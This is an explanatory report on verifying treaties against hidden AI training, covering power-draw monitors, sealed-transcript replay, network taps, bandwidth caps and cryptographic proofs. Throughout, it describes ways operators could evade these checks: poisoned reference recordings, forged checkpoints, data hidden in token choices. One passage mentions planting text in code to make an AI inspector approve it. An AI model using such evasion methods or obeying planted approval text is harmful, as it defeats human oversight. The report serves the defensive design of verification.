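A real training run lasts for weeks, so the inspector can combine many weak signs. Kimpson and colleagues give each five-minute window a value p, the share of training-free windows that score at least as high. They convert it to a weight of evidence, 1 ÷ (2√p), and multiply the weights together as new windows come in. A window in the top 1 per cent has p = 0.01 and a weight of 5, while a typical window has p = 0.5 and a weight of 0.7. The alarm goes off when the product passes 1,000, which takes five consecutive windows with a weight of 5.

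Without a hidden run, the average weight is 1, so if the windows are independent, the product has at most a one in 1,000 chance of reaching 1,000, however long the inspector watches. The method raised three alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a hidden run. Against the most successful disguise, it caught 44 per cent of runs within an hour, 75 per cent within six hours and 87 per cent within a day. Waiting longer would catch few of the rest, because in 25 of the 200 runs the evidence did not grow with time.

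All of this depends on the simulation. The software searches only between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second, but Choukse and colleagues say that in some large jobs the drops in power are tens of seconds apart. An inspector could use longer frames to search for slower rhythms. Things other than training can also produce a rhythm. The researchers found that a real chip's own power management produced one at 0.31 to 0.45 cycles per second, and large batches of inference may produce another. The software will also detect any smaller training runs that the operator has permission to carry out.

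The grid may be a bigger problem, because utilities want data centres to reduce these swings. Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that the utility Southern Company limits swings between 0.1 and 5 cycles per second to 10 megawatts where a data centre connects to the grid. The job in the *EasyRider* example would probably exceed that limit. *EasyRider*'s power supply would turn the swings into gradual changes over tens of seconds, and NVIDIA describes smoothing controls in its GB200 hardware. Software that Choukse and colleagues tested reduced the swings while slowing training by less than 5 per cent.

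Operators therefore have a legitimate reason to smooth their power draw and can do so cheaply. Smoothing weakens the sign that the inspector is looking for, but it is not evidence of guilt. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing the meter between the chips and any equipment that stores energy, but that would not help if the smoothing happened inside the chips.

### Recognising permitted work

The experiments so far looked for training, but inspectors could instead learn what permitted work looks like and treat everything else as suspicious. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, proposed giving inspectors temporary access to an operator's code, so that they know what a chip is running while they record its activity. The inspectors would later check whether the chip's behaviour stays close to one of these recorded signatures.

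Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested the idea with a current probe on one H200 running a small model of 168 million parameters. The permitted work was reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle. Kimpson used some recordings of this work to fit a second model, which gives higher scores to less familiar activity. Kimpson then used recordings of permitted work from a different day to set the threshold at the score that 95 per cent of five-second windows stayed below. The alarm went off when three of five consecutive windows exceeded this threshold.

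Over a day of testing, Kimpson hid 188 complete episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, within permitted inference. The monitor caught all of them, usually within about three seconds, although it had been given no examples of training. In separate tests of five kinds of disguise, detection rates were at least 99.9 per cent.

The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted activity, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours, including when the alarm occurred. It spent only 0.475 hours writing answers. With no alarms in that time, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 6.3 false alarms an hour (3 ÷ 0.475) for a chip that is serving customers. The test day included no prompt reading.

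### When the reference recording is wrong

The monitor can only be as reliable as its reference recordings of permitted work. Kimpson tested what happens when those recordings are incomplete or corrupt.

| Reference | Hidden training caught | Alarms on permitted work |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | All 188 episodes | One in 8.8 hours |
| Idle and prompt reading missing from both parts | No useful result, because the alarm was usually on already | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time |
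| Idle used to set the threshold but not to fit the model | None of the 188 episodes | None |
| Training makes up 5% of the recordings that set the threshold | None of the hardest hidden run | Fewer than with the complete reference |

In the second row, the inspector can at least tell that something is wrong. The last two rows are more dangerous because the monitor raises no alarm and appears to be working.

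The result in the last row arises because the inspector sets the threshold so that 5 per cent of the reference windows score above it. If 5 per cent of those windows contain training, the threshold rises to the level of their scores, and similar hidden training no longer exceeds it. Adding 18 windows of training (about a minute and a half of recordings) to 340 clean ones was enough. An operator can also corrupt the recordings used to fit the model. When full fine-tuning made up 7 per cent of those recordings, the monitor treated fine-tuning as normal and flagged none of it.

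An inspector can check for this by running known training on the chip and seeing whether the monitor flags it. The monitor in the third row flagged only 0.17 per cent of ordinary training, so one such test would have exposed it. A test with ordinary training would not expose the fault in the last row, because that monitor still flagged more than 99 per cent of such training and missed only a hidden run that looked more like permitted work. The test therefore has to use training nearly as hard to recognise as whatever the operator might hide.

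Kimpson concludes that inspectors must witness the reference recording and make sure no training takes place during it. They should also record on several days. In a rough check with short recordings, a reference from one day flagged 29 per cent of permitted answer writing from other days.

### Which approach is better

A classifier trained on examples of violations can fail on unfamiliar training or unfamiliar permitted work. Kimpson tested Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers on recordings from the new experiment, which used the same model of chip. One, trained on examples of disguised training, detected all three runs of one kind of hidden training but also misclassified every window of permitted prompt reading as training. The other wrongly flagged only 2.4 per cent of the prompt reading but missed one of the three hidden runs completely. An inspector could not have known in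 advance which result to expect.

When Kimpson trained a new classifier of the same design on the monitored chip, it did almost as well as the model of permitted work. Both caught all 188 episodes, but the classifier raised three false alarms in the 0.475 hours of answer writing, while the model raised none. The classifier's weakest result on a disguise absent from its training data was 76 per cent. Training on data from the chip and its permitted work therefore seems to matter more than the choice between the two approaches.

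A classifier's alarm means that the work resembles training, while the other monitor's alarm means only that the work does not resemble the reference. The other monitor was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time when the chip ran ordinary non-AI programs, and it also flagged runs that discarded every weight update and so trained nothing. Under a treaty that obliges operators to declare all their work, such an alarm is a reasonable ground for further questions. A cloud provider whose customers run whatever they like could hardly use this monitor, because most of its alarms would concern harmless programs.

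The three kinds of permitted work in the experiment came from one small model on one chip. A real company serves many models and changes its software often. Each change might require a new witnessed recording, and nobody has tested how quickly the recording work grows.

### False alarms on 100,000 chips

Ansari wrote in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) that no published study gave false-alarm rates for detecting training from power readings. The later experiments give some, but only from single chips and a simulation, and the rates look very different for a whole data centre.

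At one false alarm per 8.8 chip-hours, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. The real rate may be higher, since the chip was idle for nearly the whole test. At 6.3 false alarms per chip-hour, the upper bound for answer writing, there would be 630,000 an hour. To get only one false alarm a day from all 100,000 chips, the inspector would need a monitor that raised one per 2.4 million chip-hours. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a monitor is that good would take 7.2 million chip-hours of permitted work without an alarm, or three days on all 100,000 chips.

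However, the inspector can count how many chips are in alarm at once instead of investigating each alarm, because a sizeable prohibited run occupies many chips for a long time. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm for at most about 0.1 per cent of idle time, which would mean no more than about 100 of 100,000 idle chips at any moment. A training run on 1,000 chips would add about 1,000 more, and they would stay in alarm for days or weeks.

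This works only if false alarms are independent, but a software update could change the behaviour of every chip at once. If an outdated reference flagged 29 per cent of permitted work, as in Kimpson's check, about 29,000 chips could trigger false alarms at the same time, and a hidden run on 1,000 chips would be hard to notice among them.

Inspectors can also pool the power readings before looking for a pattern. This helps because when N sources rise and fall together, their combined swing grows in proportion to N, while the combined noise of N independent sources grows only with √N (Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026, *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*).

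Suppose training makes each chip's power draw swing by one unit, and its random variation is also one unit. On a meter that covers 100,000 chips, the noise is √100,000, or about 316 units. A run on 1,000 of the chips produces a swing of 1,000 units, which is easy to see, but a run on 100 chips produces a swing of only 100 units, which is hidden by the noise. A meter that covers 1,000 chips has noise of about 32 units, so it would show the 100-chip run if all 100 chips were behind it. A run on 100 chips can reach the draft treaty's limit on fine-tuning in about a month, so enforcing that limit may require meters on rows or racks of chips.

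Chaudhary and colleagues' own method compares substations, the points where data centres connect to the grid. It measures how much of the variation at N substations comes from one shared pattern. In the simplest case, where every pair has the same correlation ρ, that share is:

shared pattern = (1 + (N − 1)ρ) ÷ N

With three substations, the result is one third if they vary independently and 0.87 if ρ is 0.8. The calculation also shows which sites take part, so it might reveal a single run spread over several data centres. The researchers tested the method only on a grid simulator with three data centres. They aimed to protect the grid, so they did not consider an operator who wants to avoid detection.

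### Using energy to limit hidden computation

To enforce a limit on the size of a run, an inspector also needs to know how much computation took place. Every operation uses energy, so the total energy used should set a maximum on the amount of computation. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how useful that maximum is when the operator is trying to hide something.

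The difficulty is that energy per operation is not constant. It depends on the chip's voltage, the number format and even the values it multiplies, none of which the meter can measure. The same reading could come from a modest amount of expensive computation or a larger amount of cheap computation. The energy available for hidden work gives this limit:

hidden share = h × (highest − lowest cost of declared work) ÷ lowest cost of hidden work + allowance for overhead

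Here the costs are energy per operation, and h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses. The uncertainty applies to every declared operation, so the total uncertainty is larger on busier machines. The time that the declared work leaves free sets a second limit on how much hidden work is possible.

In measurements on NVIDIA A100 chips, the meter could not rule out hidden work of up to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because some number formats run faster than the declared one. This worst case may not be achievable in practice, but the researchers found a schedule that would hide work equal to at least 0.41 times the declared capacity. The worst case fell to 0.059 times if the inspector could re-run the declared work under the same conditions and the operator accepted the strictest limits considered.

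Even 0.059 of peak capacity is a lot of computation in a large data centre. An A100 can perform at most 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in a common number format, so an operator with 10,000 of them could hide 10²⁴ operations, the draft treaty's limit for training, in about 63 days. At 0.41, it would take nine days. Energy readings are therefore much better for detecting training than for measuring how much is taking place.

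### What the inspector has to trust

Rahman and Tajdari's results depend on hardware that stops the operator from falsifying the chip's readings, and they list three protections it would need. The monitoring program must read the values through a path that the operator cannot alter. The chip must sign the readings with a built-in key, in a way that prevents anyone from reusing old readings. It must also check at start-up that the monitoring program is the approved version.

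Kimpson, Baker and Graham wrote in October that such protections do not yet exist. Ansari considers workload classification ready for use where operators cooperate. Estimates for more ambitious hardware, which would count operations on the chip, are 18 months to four years for development, plus four years to install enough of it. Ansari argues that the realistic aim is hardware that reveals tampering afterwards, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, because a state could probably defeat any protection eventually.

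Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, looked for signals that might remain usable even if neither the chip nor the computer around it can be trusted. They ran their own measurement tasks and found that changes in timing and memory delays reveal how heavily a chip is being used. But heavy use does not necessarily mean training, and the measurement tasks still run on the operator's hardware.

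A sensor that belongs to the inspector avoids most of these problems, because the readings never pass through the operator's software. But the inspector must trust that the sensor was properly fitted and sealed, and that it covers all the power the chip receives. Kimpson's probe, for example, did not measure the current that enters through the chip's slot on the circuit board. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that probes on individual chips would require continuous monitoring on site. A few meters covering whole rows or buildings would be easier to guard, but the signal from small runs would be weaker.

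The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), lists measurements of power, heat and network traffic among its permitted verification methods. According to its commentary, reasonable assurance would probably also require some combination of tamper-proof cameras, protections built into the chips, and inspectors on site.

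## Protocol analysis: re-running declared training from sealed records

Power readings can show that a chip is probably training, but they reveal almost nothing about the model or the data. The operator can declare those details, and the inspector then has to verify them. The most direct test is replay, which means rerunning a sample of the declared work and checking that it gives the recorded result. As with sampled documents, the operator has to seal the record before the sample is chosen, and replay cannot reveal work left out of the record.

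### From one chip to a training history

The framework in Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* starts with chips saving fingerprints of model weights at random moments. A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so each chip holds a part called a shard, with millions or billions of weights. The chip's built-in software briefly pauses the work, copies the shard to the operator's storage and computes its fingerprint. The fingerprint stays in memory that only this software can write to, or goes to a server that the inspector trusts. The moments have to be random because an operator who knew the schedule could swap in innocuous weights just beforehand.

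The operator also keeps a training transcript for every run. It contains the code and settings, the training data in the order the run used it, and checkpoints, which are copies of all the weights, saved at intervals. The settings include the random seed, a number from which the software generates all its random choices. The inspector receives only fingerprints of the transcript.

The inspector then picks chips at random and either visits them or has them shipped to a neutral site. The inspector confirms each chip's serial number, which shows that the operator still has the chip, checks for physical tampering, and collects the saved fingerprints. For each fingerprint, the operator must produce the matching shard and a transcript that leads to it.

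The replay runs on a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection or permanent storage. The cluster loads a checkpoint, repeats the next stretch of training and compares the result with the shard from the chip. If they match, the cluster can test the transcript against the rule by adding up the computation, sampling the data or examining the finished model. The inspector learns only whether the operator passed.

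Two different runs would almost never produce the same shard by chance. Even if each weight could take only two values, a shard of a million weights would have 2^1,000,000 possible states. An operator who cannot forge a transcript therefore has to reveal the real one or refuse. Shavit relies on later inspections to detect tampering, because most attacks on a chip's protections would leave physical damage.

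### What the sampling figures assume

Shavit arrives at 771 inspections a year, for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP among 100,000 chips, by assuming that each chip performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At that rate, the run occupies 314 chips for a year. A chip has a 95 per cent chance of saving at least one fingerprint in 30 days. Each inspection therefore has about a 0.3 per cent chance of finding a fingerprint from the run.

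The assumed speed is cautious. At a more realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the run would need 785 chips, and about 310 inspections a year would be enough.

The figures also assume that a prohibited run reaches at least twice the legal limit, which makes them look better than they are. A fingerprint from before the run crossed the limit does not prove a violation, because the operator could have stopped there, so the guarantee does not cover runs that exceed the limit by less. To catch runs that only just exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the inspector would have to plan for a limit of 5 × 10²³, which roughly doubles the number of inspections.

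Shavit also estimated how many inspectors it would take to monitor ten million chips, each three times as fast. Faster chips make a run harder to find because it needs fewer of them, so catching a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. Catching a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would require about 2,300 inspectors.

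### Proof-of-learning

The replay step comes from proof-of-learning, a scheme that Jia and colleagues published in 2021 to settle disputes over who owns a model. A thief may have the final weights but not the history that produced them. The owner presents checkpoints saved every k steps. A judge chooses some neighbouring pairs, repeats the k steps from the earlier checkpoint of each pair, and accepts the history if:

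distance between the recorded and repeated checkpoints < ε

The distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between their weights. The tolerance, ε, allows for the small numerical differences that occur even in an honest repetition.

Forgers can exploit the tolerance. A thief can invent a chain of checkpoints from random starting weights to the stolen ones, each less than ε from the one before, and pair it with training data that barely changes the weights. Every repeated stretch will then end close enough to the next invented checkpoint. Researchers published attacks of this kind in 2022. Other attacks exploited how the verifier chose which stretches to repeat. The original procedure focused on those where the weights had changed most, so a forger could do honest training there and invent the rest. Choosing the stretches at random removes this second weakness but not the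 first.

A treaty inspector has a harder task than the judge, because the operator knows the true history, can alter only the parts it wants to hide, and may be willing to use more computation on the forgery than on the original run. Shavit therefore defined a stricter goal, proof-of-training-transcript. A protocol that met this goal would nearly always accept an honest transcript, and forging one with substantially different data or settings would require a very large amount of computation. Shavit had no protocol proven to meet the goal and left finding one to future research.

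### Making forgery harder

One safeguard is to require every run to start from random weights generated from a short, known seed. Otherwise an operator could present one long run as many short ones, each starting where the last ended.

The operator could also register a commitment to the settings and the order of the data before training starts. It cannot yet know what weights a chip will hold when the chip saves a fingerprint, so it cannot design false data that lead to those weights. This is difficult to apply to reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own training data during training. The inspector can also keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does, so that the operator must register a transcript without knowing all the tests it must pass.

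Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud added another test in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). A model temporarily remembers text that it has just trained on, so its loss on that text falls further than its loss on similar text, and then partly recovers. If the operator declares that the model saw certain documents between the 40th and 41st checkpoints, the inspector can measure the loss on those documents at both. If there is no unusual fall, the declaration is probably false. This takes much less computation than repeating the training. The researchers also had the operator commit to the random seed in advance. In their experiments, these checks caught every known attack on proof-of-learning.

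The test examines documents the operator declared, so it does not directly reveal forbidden documents left out of the declaration. If a run of a billion documents included 1,000 forbidden ones, they might affect only a few stretches of training. To detect the forbidden documents, the inspector would have to repeat one of those stretches and notice a difference larger than the tolerance.

Baker and colleagues list further checks, such as confirming that the corrections to the weights at different steps mostly differ from one another. An inspector must also rule out gluing, in which the operator presents stretches of different runs as consecutive parts of one. Unlike Shavit's inspector, theirs may be able to show, by accounting for the operator's chips, that the operator had no more computation available for a forgery than the declared run would use. Even so, Baker and colleagues consider it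 unclear which checks would be sufficient.

### Storage against computation

More frequent checkpoints reduce the computation needed for each check but take up more storage. For the 70-billion-parameter model, a checkpoint would take about a terabyte, including the extra numbers the training program needs to resume. With 1,000 checkpoints, the operator would store about a petabyte (1,000 terabytes), and each segment between checkpoints would cover 0.1 per cent of the run.

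Re-running 29 stretches would catch most operators who fabricated a tenth of the run. It would use 2.9 per cent of the run's computation and take a trusted cluster of 100 chips 53 days. Saving ten times as many checkpoints would cut the time to about five days but require ten petabytes of storage.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes dividing the work even more finely. Its system, AFTUNE, is for customers who pay a company to fine-tune a model whose weights they cannot see. The company records the numbers that pass between groups of layers in the model and gives the customer fingerprints of them. The customer then chooses a block, which is a group of layers over a range of steps, and a protected part of a chip recomputes only that block. The number of checks depends on the share of blocks that are false, so smaller blocks reduce the total computation. But they also require the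 company to record many more intermediate results.

### Recording traffic instead of weights

Shavit's framework needs chips with special logging software and protected memory. A 2026 design from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute is meant to work with existing chips because it monitors the cables. Cankaya (2026) presents the design as a working draft in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* and asks experts to find its faults.

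The inspector and operator first enclose a group of chips so that information can enter and leave only through monitored cables. For inference, the group might contain a few hundred chips. When a customer sends a question, a network tap copies the question and the answer, along with everything else on the cable. The tap computes a fingerprint for each batch of traffic without interpreting it, and sends out only the fingerprints, which serve as commitments.

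A simple glass splitter delivers the same fingerprints to both sides. The operator recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap sends out nothing else. The operator also retransmits the signal before it leaves the building, so the tap cannot hide information in the timing or the light itself. The operator keeps the full traffic and a manifest, which is a list of what each stretch of fingerprints represents, such as the answer to a particular request.

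Days or years later, the inspector picks fingerprints at random. The operator must bring the matching traffic and the details needed to repeat the computation to an isolated room in the data centre. The room contains at least three small clusters with different hardware and software. The operator trusts one, the inspector another, and a third party the last. Each cluster checks the traffic against the fingerprints, repeats the declared work and applies the agreed rules. A result leaves the room only if the clusters agree, and by default it contains little more than a list of the fingerprints they checked.

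An operator who cannot produce matching traffic fails immediately. If a repeated answer differs from the recorded one, the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault. Both sides would need an agreed procedure for finding out which, and Cankaya leaves its political details open. If the clusters' outputs differ from one another, no result leaves the room. Outsiders can still learn something from the missing result, so a dishonest inspector could leak secrets one bit at a time by deliberately causing faults. Cankaya therefore proposes limiting the number of faults.

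### How many requests to replay

When everything is recorded, the inspector needs to replay very little of it. Cankaya gives the example of a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers 17 billion requests a day. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second each, those chips would perform about 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day.

If the inspector replays 210 random requests a day and all of them match, then by the rule of three at most 1.4 per cent of one day's requests could be false. That allows up to 10²³ FLOP of hidden computation, which is the draft treaty's limit on fine-tuning. The operator cannot hide more by spreading the work over more days, because the inspector's sample grows at the same rate as the fleet's total work. The calculation assumes that requests are of similar size, that replay exposes every false one, and that nothing is missing from the record.

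However, the design suits inference better than training. Chips in a training run exchange far more data with one another than an inference service exchanges with its customers, so the inspector would have to enclose the whole training cluster or record random samples of its internal traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) specifies a tap only for the traffic that serves customers. It leaves the replay method and the physical search for secret transmitters to other researchers. At first, such a system would find prohibited training mostly by testing the claim that a group of chips ran only inference.

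The tap is still only a design. An Oxford summary of *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that developing a demonstration device would cost roughly as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably have to shut data centres down until better verification allowed them to reopen.

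### Whose hardware runs the replay

If the inspector trusts the replay hardware, the inspector can be sure exactly which program and weights produced an answer, and can compare them with an approved list. But that hardware then processes the operator's secrets and its customers' messages.

Isolation protects model weights much better than it protects short secrets, such as a description of a new training method. If the hardware could leak 1,000 bits per second, leaking a trillion 8-bit weights would take about 250 years. Leaking a 1,000-word description of the method, which is about 48,000 bits, would take 48 seconds. Cankaya accepts that even a few bits could matter, but argues that both sides can guard the room very closely because it might contain only three racks of equipment.

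Replay on the operator's own hardware avoids this risk. The inspector receives only fingerprints and a few facts about each piece of work, such as the size of its input and output. The inspector can confirm that some program turns the registered input into the registered output, but cannot see the program, which could be training that the operator declared as something else.

Cankaya also proposes a way for the isolated room to use fast commercial chips that the inspector does not trust. A much simpler device, which the inspector does trust, gives the chip the inputs but not the recorded result, then compares that result with the chip's output. Even a chip designed to conceal violations cannot fake a match without access to the recorded result. Zero-knowledge proofs, which confirm a statement while revealing nothing else, might eventually replace the room. *Zero knowledge verification for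 frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) argues that they can work for the largest training runs.

### Pieces too small for training

An inspector who cannot see the program a data centre is running may still be able to rule out frontier training if the work divides into small enough separate pieces. Reuter and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, call the work compartmentalized if each piece has a small input, a small output and limited computation. They argue that inference naturally has this property and that frontier training cannot, even with algorithms designed to evade the test.

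The operator first registers a commitment to the model's weights and inference code, which then stay frozen. Every output must be reproducible from the weights, the code, and its own small input, and nothing else may carry over from one output to the next. The inspector picks outputs at random, and the operator reproduces them within the limits.

A very long request to the 70-billion-parameter model, at a million tokens, takes up about 2 megabytes. Processing it takes 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, at 2 FLOP per weight per token. The model's full training run used 15 million times as many tokens and 45 million times as much computation.

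An operator might try to cut the run into millions of pieces that each stay within the limits. But every training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so each piece would need the current training state as an input. That state takes up about a terabyte, 500,000 times the 2 megabytes allowed. Passing on only the changes to the weights would still take 70 gigabytes at one byte per weight, so the operator would have to compress them by another factor of 35,000 without ruining the training.

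A common method for small fine-tuning runs, however, leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on, which may have only a few million weights. An add-on with a million weights takes up 2 megabytes and would fit within the limit.

Reinforcement learning could also go undetected, because the model's attempts at a task are ordinary inference and each would pass the test. A much smaller group of hidden chips could use those attempts to calculate new weights. The operator would then have to load the new weights onto the monitored chips, so the inspector must control how often the frozen package can change and find out where each new version came from.

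### Small numerical differences

All these forms of replay are weaker if an honest repetition can give a different answer. Chips round each result to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions matters. In a common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, while subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1.

A chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order of addition, which affects rounding, can change with the chip model, the software or the number of requests the chip is processing together. In training, each step builds on the last, so tiny differences grow. In inference, a small difference can change one token and, as a result, the rest of the answer.

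The inspector can allow for this by setting a tolerance, which the operator can exploit. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), Cankaya's study of exact replay, warns that numerical noise gives an operator a plausible excuse for a mismatch and a place to hide messages. An operator who can choose freely between two acceptable tokens once in every 100 can hide one bit per 100 tokens. At that rate, if the fleet in Cankaya's example wrote 500 tokens per answer, it could send out more than 10 gigabytes of hidden data a day, and every answer would still pass inspection.

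The alternative is to make the software give identical results every time. The Chinese developer DeepSeek describes such software in detail in its technical report on DeepSeek-V4. The software fixes the order of the additions, so a result does not depend on which other requests the chip is handling. DeepSeek reports a minimal loss of speed. Thinking Machines, an American developer that also uses repeatable software for production training, reports a loss of 5 per cent. At that rate, the 18-day run in the earlier example would take about a day longer. The loss of speed is therefore a weak objection, at least for developers who can write such software.

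### Freezing the software

Exact repetition may also require the same type of chip and the same software. *EigenAI* (2026) describes an inference service in which each request specifies the software package, the type of chip and the version of the driver (the program that controls the chip). Anyone who disputes an answer can have independent verifiers repeat the computation under the same conditions, and the company that ran the original computation has money at stake.

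This is manageable for a service that chooses its own equipment. Under a treaty, the inspector would have to preserve every combination of chip and software that any operator had used, for as long as the records could be challenged. Operators change their software often, sometimes to fix security faults, and old chips eventually break. Shavit suggests a separate trusted cluster for each type of chip and admits that maintaining them could be quite challenging.

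Cankaya argues that the inspector needs only enough information to reproduce the order of the additions. For inference, the operator would record the chip model, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips, and how many requests it processed together. Only the last of these, a single number, changes from moment to moment. Ordinary processors could then imitate the original chip. Cankaya demonstrated this with Qwen3 4B, a small open model, but did not optimise the program for speed.

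A slow imitation of the chips may be good enough when the inspector replays only a few hundred requests a day. It would be much less practical for training. Replaying a single stretch covering 0.1 per cent of the 70-billion-parameter run takes 6.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the inspector would probably need real chips of the right type.

### Unfamiliar programs

A perfect match proves that the operator declared the program it actually ran. The inspector still has to decide whether that program is allowed. This is simple if the program and its weights are already on an approved list, because the inspector only has to compare fingerprints, but it is harder for new models and new code.

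Rice's theorem (1953) rules out any method that correctly decides how every possible program behaves. The inspector can work within this limit by accepting only programs written in a restricted form, or by rejecting any program it cannot understand, even though this causes false alarms.

Looking for a backward pass can also miss some training. Evolution strategies, an existing family of training methods, make random changes to the weights, then move the weights towards the changes that scored well. They use only forward passes, so each calculation looks like inference. They are usually much less efficient for large models, but an operator might accept that to keep the training secret.

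AI systems could read the code and records for the inspector. Cankaya describes an AI inspector, built by Hausenloy and Li with Anthropic's Claude, that distinguished training from inference and estimated the size of the model being run. It worked from chip readings such as power and temperature, so the demonstration does not show that it could recognise disguised training code. An operator could also plant text in the code that instructs the AI inspector to approve it.

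### Work outside the record

A flawless replay gives the inspector no information about unmonitored chips. Shavit expects to exempt some chips, because many do work that involves no model weights, such as climate modelling. The guarantee would apply only to chips that are not exempt.

Cankaya's design depends on the enclosure around the chips, because an operator might send data past the taps by radio or along the power cables. Cankaya considers it unrealistic to block such channels completely and aims to keep them below a few thousand bits per second. At 1,000 bits per second, sending 70 gigabytes of changes to a large model's weights would take almost 18 years, but sending a 2-megabyte add-on from a small fine-tuning run would take less than four and a half hours.

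Monitored chips can also do undeclared work between declared jobs. The usual answer is compute accounting, in which the operator accounts for so much of the chips' time that too little remains for a violation. Scher and Thiergart point out a difficulty with this in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Training programs often discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later. An operator could declare this extra computation but use the time for something else.

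A training program that repeats the whole forward pass uses 8 FLOP per weight per token instead of 6. For the 70-billion-parameter run, the difference is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice the draft treaty's limit for an entire training run. Replaying the run would not expose the substitution, because the final weights are the same whether or not the chips repeated those calculations. Scher and Thiergart suggest that physically limiting the data passed between groups of chips may avoid the problem, since the limit does not depend on how efficient or complete the declared work is.

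## Prototypes: limits on data flow, memory wipes and cryptographic proofs

Replay requires an operator to share its records, even if only with machines in a guarded room. An inspector could see less and still rule out most training by limiting how fast data moves between groups of chips, making the operator wipe the chips' memory, or asking for a cryptographic proof of what the chips computed. Engineers have built early prototypes of the wipes and proofs, but the evidence for limits on data flow still comes mostly from calculations.

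### A speed limit between racks

Data centres house AI chips in racks, which are cabinets where dozens of chips share very fast connections. Two networks usually connect the racks. During training, the backend network carries the corrections that keep all copies of the weights the same. The frontend network carries customers' questions and the model's answers.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into pods of, for example, 128 chips. The chips in a pod would communicate at full speed, but the pod's link to the outside would be fast enough only for text. Scher and Thiergart think this would take minor changes to existing technology, and the inspector would need access to the building but not to any code. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence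 until 2040, would have operators remove the backend network altogether.

Removing it would achieve little without a cap on the frontend network, because a single link of 400 gigabits per second can carry a terabyte in 20 seconds. Suppose a model has a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, and the inspector caps each rack's traffic at 10 megabytes per second. Sending one full update then takes:

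10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁷ bytes per second = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours

If a training step normally takes ten seconds and the racks exchange a full update after each one, the cap makes training about 10,000 times slower. Even a 1,000-fold slowdown might be enough, because if 0.1 per cent of the world's chips are hidden from inspectors, those chips can train at a thousandth of the world's full speed regardless of the cap.

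Text fits easily under the cap. In Cankaya's example of 200,000 chips answering 17 billion requests a day, a rack of 72 chips would write about 35,000 tokens per second, assuming 500 tokens per answer. At four bytes per token, that is 0.14 megabytes per second. Video takes up more of the cap, since a compressed high-definition stream might use 1 megabyte per second and ten of them would fill it. Large inference services also pass intermediate results between racks, so their operators would have to rewrite the software to keep each request within one rack or pod.

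Anthropic already uses a similar limit to slow theft, according to Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues. It caps uploads so that copying a model's weights out of its systems would take a long time. They point out that inference servers produce about a terabyte of tokens a day, and that a company can't easily restrict this traffic because it is the product. An operator who replaced all that text with disguised weight data could move a full update every day. The inspector therefore needs a way to check that the text is real, such as replay or a cryptographic proof.

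The cap also has to apply to incoming data, or hidden chips could quickly send new weights to the monitored ones. Under the cap, a full set of new weights would take 28 hours to arrive, but a 2-megabyte add-on from a small fine-tuning run would take a fifth of a second.

### Training that communicates less

The 10,000-fold slowdown assumes that racks exchange full updates after every step. Some training methods communicate far less because each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps before sending out a compressed summary of how its weights have changed. The groups then average these changes and continue training.

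Suppose each group trains for five minutes and compresses its model updates into 27 gigabytes, which take 45 minutes to send under the cap. If the chips wait during the transfer, training is ten times slower, a much weaker obstacle than a 10,000-fold slowdown. If they keep training, they lose almost no time, but each copy of the model drifts away from the others for 45 minutes. Whether this works depends on how much drift the training can tolerate before the averaged model stops improving.

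Nobody has published a good answer for frontier models. Public experiments have used much smaller models, and far fewer copies than an operator would need to evade such a cap. With one copy per rack of 72 chips, an operator with a 100,000-chip data centre would have to average about 1,400 copies. Each rack would also have to receive the combined changes, which probably compress less well than the changes from a single rack. A cap that works today might be too high once this kind of distributed training improves, and Scher and Thiergart list such progress among the main difficulties for verification.

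A small run needs no outside communication. At the chip speed used in the earlier examples, one pod of 128 chips reaches 10²³ FLOP, the draft treaty's limit on fine-tuning, in 23 days. It could then send out a trillion trained weights in 28 hours without exceeding the cap.

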